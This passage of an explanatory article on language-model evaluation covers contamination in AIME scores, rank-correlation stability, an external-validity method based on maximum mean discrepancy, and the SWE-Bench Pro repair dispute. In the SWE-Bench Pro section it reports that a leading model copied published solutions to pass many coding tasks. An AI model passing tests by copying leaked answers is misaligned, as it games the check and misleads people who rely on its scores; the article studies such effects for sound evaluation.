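| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 | 0.88 |
| AIME 2024 (hard, in circulation for longer) | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 | 0.81 |

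Rewriting the problems didn't lower scores on Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as AIME's, so rewriting probably doesn't make hard problems harder in general. Scores fell twice as far on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025, which had circulated for less time, and the same pattern appeared when two other models wrote the variants. This is good evidence that familiarity with the problems raised the original AIME scores, though only the companies that hold the training data could confirm it.

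Scores on GSM8K hardly changed, yet it has the lowest rank correlation of the four, the reverse of what happened with ImageNet. The correlation is probably low because the models' scores are so close together that small changes reorder them. On AIME 2024, GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. Some of that drop may be chance, because a score of 85% on 30 problems has a standard error of up to 6.5 points.

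Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared how 47 public models ranked on the original questions from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of them. The rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. With newly generated questions instead of paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972. Rankings would differ somewhat even if no test questions had leaked into the training data. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that rankings from two random halves of the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.985 for GSM8K and 0.943 for WinoGrande.

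Their models are old, from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and a correlation near 1 says little about any particular pair. The formula for the rank correlation of n models is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places each model moves. Suppose that first and second place swap, then third and fourth, and so on down the list. That moves 46 of the 47 models by one place, so Σd² = 46 and the correlation is still 0.997. A leaderboard can therefore be almost perfectly stable overall while half of its neighbouring pairs, including the top two, change order. A claim that a new model beats the previous best is usually about such a pair.

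Leakage can change how models rank when it affects some more than others. To test this, *CoEval* (2026) deliberately trained a very small model on 200 public science questions. The model then answered all 200 correctly, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. The small model's drop is clear, but with only 100 questions, the 7-point gap between the models could be due to chance.

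Two versions of a test can also rank models the same way on average while their scores on individual subjects agree poorly. *YourBench* (2025) describes an automatic rebuild of seven subjects from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Eight models kept the same order on average, but the correlation between old and new scores across all 56 combinations of model and subject was only 0.30. This may partly be because the new questions were much harder in some subjects than in others, which would lower the correlation even if the models kept their order within each subject.

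### How likely is a repeat study to agree?

Rebuilding a benchmark shows whether one comparison held up once. In *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, Matteucci and Neumann (2026) instead estimate the probability that a repeated study would agree with the original, and how many experiments a study needs for that probability to be high.

They divide the conditions of an experiment into fixed factors, which stay the same when the experiment is repeated, and random factors, which are drawn again. In one of their examples, three language models each try to find the checkmating move in a chess position. The number of worked examples in the prompt is fixed and the position is random. The models are ranked on each position, with those that find the move tied for first and the others tied for second.

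A study with n positions therefore produces n rankings. Its external validity is the probability that two independent studies of this size give similar collections of results:

Pr(MMD ≤ ε)

MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections. To calculate it, the researcher chooses a kernel, a function that scores how alike two results are, with 1 meaning that they are the same in every respect that matters. Then

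MMD² = average similarity within study 1 + average similarity within study 2 − 2 × average similarity between the studies

The researcher chooses a kernel to fit the research question. One kernel compares only a particular model's position, to test whether that model keeps its place. Another tests whether the same models come out on top by dividing the number of models in both top groups by the number in at least one. A third tests the ranking as a whole by counting the pairs of models that two rankings order differently.

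Suppose two studies each compare models A and B on four datasets and record which model wins on each. A wins on three datasets in the first study and on two in the second. Two results have a similarity of 1 if they have the same winner and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 10/16 within the first study, 8/16 within the second and 8/16 between them, so MMD² = 0.625 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.125 and MMD is about 0.35.

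Since few people have a feel for values of ε, Matteucci and Neumann derive it from δ, the average dissimilarity between results that the researcher will accept. For this kernel, ε = √(2δ). The two studies agree at δ = 0.1, where the tolerance ε is 0.45, but not at δ = 0.05, where it is 0.32.

If A really wins on 75% of all datasets, each study needs a little under 30 of them for a 95% chance of agreeing at the stricter tolerance. If A and B each win half the time, about 40 are enough. In that case the two studies agree that neither model is better, so high external validity doesn't mean that one model reliably wins. In fact, every study becomes externally valid if it is large enough, because

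external validity ≥ 1 − 2(1 − k̄) / (ε²n)

where k̄ is the average similarity of two randomly drawn results. The useful output is the number of experiments needed, and this bound greatly overestimates it. When A wins 75% of the time, it asks for 150 datasets.

Matteucci and Neumann get a better estimate from the fact that, as studies grow, the typical MMD between them shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Their procedure is as follows:

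1. Run ten experiments.
2. Repeatedly draw pairs of smaller studies from the results. For each size, find the MMD that 95% of the pairs stay within.
3. Extend the 1/√n curve to the size at which this value reaches ε.
4. If that size is larger than the number of experiments so far, run ten more and estimate again.

For example, if 95% of pairs of five-experiment studies have an MMD of at most 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.312, the estimate is 5 × (0.6/0.312)² ≈ 18.5, which rounds up to 19 experiments.

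They applied the method to an earlier comparison of 32 encoders, which turn categories such as blood group into numbers that a model can use. They treated the datasets as random and held the model, its tuning and the performance measure fixed in each of 48 combinations. To determine which encoders are best, a typical combination needed about 15 datasets at δ = 0.1. They also simulated a new study with one of these combinations, asking about the whole ranking at δ = 0.05. The study stopped after 20 datasets, when the estimated number needed was 13. With 30 or 40 datasets the estimate was 12, and using all 40, the external validity of a 13-dataset study was 0.975. That check isn't independent, since the 40 datasets include the first 20.

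The other case study used results for 45 language models on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2023. It fixed the task and the number of examples in the prompt, and treated the subtasks as random. For some combinations of task and number of examples, external validity was close to 1 for a study of any size. Matteucci and Neumann explain that this can happen when most models fail most subtasks, because the models then tie in every ranking. The rankings from two such studies are almost identical but give no reason to prefer any model. Missing results may have added to the ties, since they counted as the worst rank.

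The estimates apply only to the pool of datasets or subtasks the samples come from. If a pool contains mostly small, tidy datasets, the ranking on 13 of them may reliably predict the ranking on another 13 but not on hospital records. Matteucci and Neumann tested the accuracy of their estimated study sizes on only one artificial distribution of rankings, and they warn that a study can stop too early if the estimate is too low.

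### What can vary in a language-model evaluation

The division into fixed and random factors is useful even without the mathematics. Which factors to hold fixed depends on the claim.

| What can vary | Hold it fixed for a claim about | Vary it for a claim about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test items | Scores on one public test set | A kind of task |
| Wording of the prompt | A product with a built-in prompt | What a model can do however people phrase the request |
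| Sampling, the random choice of words | A set of stored answers | How a model usually performs |
| Random seed in training | One finished model | A training method |
| Model version | A named model | A prompt that should work with any good model |
| Tools and agent software | Which model is better in the same software | Complete products, each with its own software |
| Grader | Which model is better by a given standard | A ranking that should not depend on who grades |

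*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) separates two easily confused sources of this variation. Repeating the same prompt with the same settings measures the effects of random sampling, small arithmetic differences and unannounced changes to the model. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning tests whether the result depends on the phrasing. A model might give the same answer to one prompt 50 times and a different answer to a paraphrase of it.

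A fair comparison of two models needs the same grader for both, because changing the grader can change every score. The software package *JudgeArena* (2026) reruns several benchmarks in which one language model judges the answers of others. It uses its own judging method, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on the published leaderboards.

The model version and settings belong in the claim as well. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive writing, therefore recommends dating every run and repeating it when the provider changes the model. Companies often publish much less. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) discusses the coding scores published with several releases in September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored far lower than both. But the companies had given very little information about the prompts,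 tools and sampling behind the scores, so the models may have taken quite different tests.

### A dispute over coding scores

A dispute over SWE-Bench Pro shows how much the procedure can matter. Each task in this benchmark requires an AI agent to change real software, and hidden tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the older SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

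Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so correct solutions failed, while others checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. The share of broken tasks is therefore not enough to tell whether the scores were too high or too low.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They changed 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. These changes and removals affected far more than 30% of the original tasks, but 223 of the changes were only to the files used for grading. For each rewritten instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original solved the task from the new text alone.

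Dan and colleagues also cut off the agents' internet access, because the real solutions are public. One leading model had copied published solutions in 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks without access to them. They also cite a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. Chance differences between two runs would produce about as many changes in each direction, so blocking the leaks did affect the model's results.

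Leaked benchmark tasks affect some models' scores more than others. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that removing contaminated tasks from the older SWE-bench Verified changed success rates by 42.5% for models from 2023 and by 5.2% for models from 2025. One old model's lead over another may therefore deserve more suspicion than a recent model's lead.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks, while Dan and colleagues argue that a repaired benchmark is still useful. OpenAI's argument is stronger for the best systems. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks and Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, so the test can't distinguish between them, just as BIG-bench couldn't distinguish between models that all failed. The test can still distinguish weaker systems, since the weakest of the 11 solved 87.2%. These scores can't be compared with scores on the original version because both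 the tasks and the rules have changed.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends, in its checklist, that benchmark builders keep some items secret for later use. Someone could then use those items to replicate a result years later without recreating the original process, which proved difficult with ImageNet.

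### Rewording "model A is better than model B"

Suppose someone looks at the SWE-Bench Pro V2 results and writes, "Gemini 3.8 Flash is better at coding than Claude Sonnet 5." The evidence is as follows.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent software | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code |
| Reasoning effort | High | Extra high |
| All 642 tasks (95% interval) | 94.9% (92.9–96.3%) | 93.2% (91.4–94.9%) |
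| The 51 tasks in the Hard split | 58.8% | 88.2% |

If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval for the 1.7-point lead runs from about −0.9 to 4.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would give a better interval, but this requires the individual results.

Sonnet 5 solved 45 of the hard tasks and Gemini solved 30. By subtraction, Gemini failed about 12 of the other 591 tasks and Sonnet 5 about 38. The small overall difference therefore combines two large differences in opposite directions. Whether Sonnet 5 is better at hard problems depends on how Dan and colleagues chose the hard tasks. If they picked tasks partly because Gemini failed them, the same pattern would appear even if the two systems were equally good.

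The systems also ran in different agent software and at different effort settings, so the results compare two complete set-ups. The evidence supports a claim such as "In tests published in October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash in mini-swe-agent and Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code solved similar shares of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 (94.9% and 93.2%). Sonnet 5 solved many more of the 51 tasks labelled hard."

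To learn more about the models themselves, someone would have to run both several times in the same software on newly written tasks. A company that only wants to choose between the two products could test each in its own software on a sample of the company's recent bugs.
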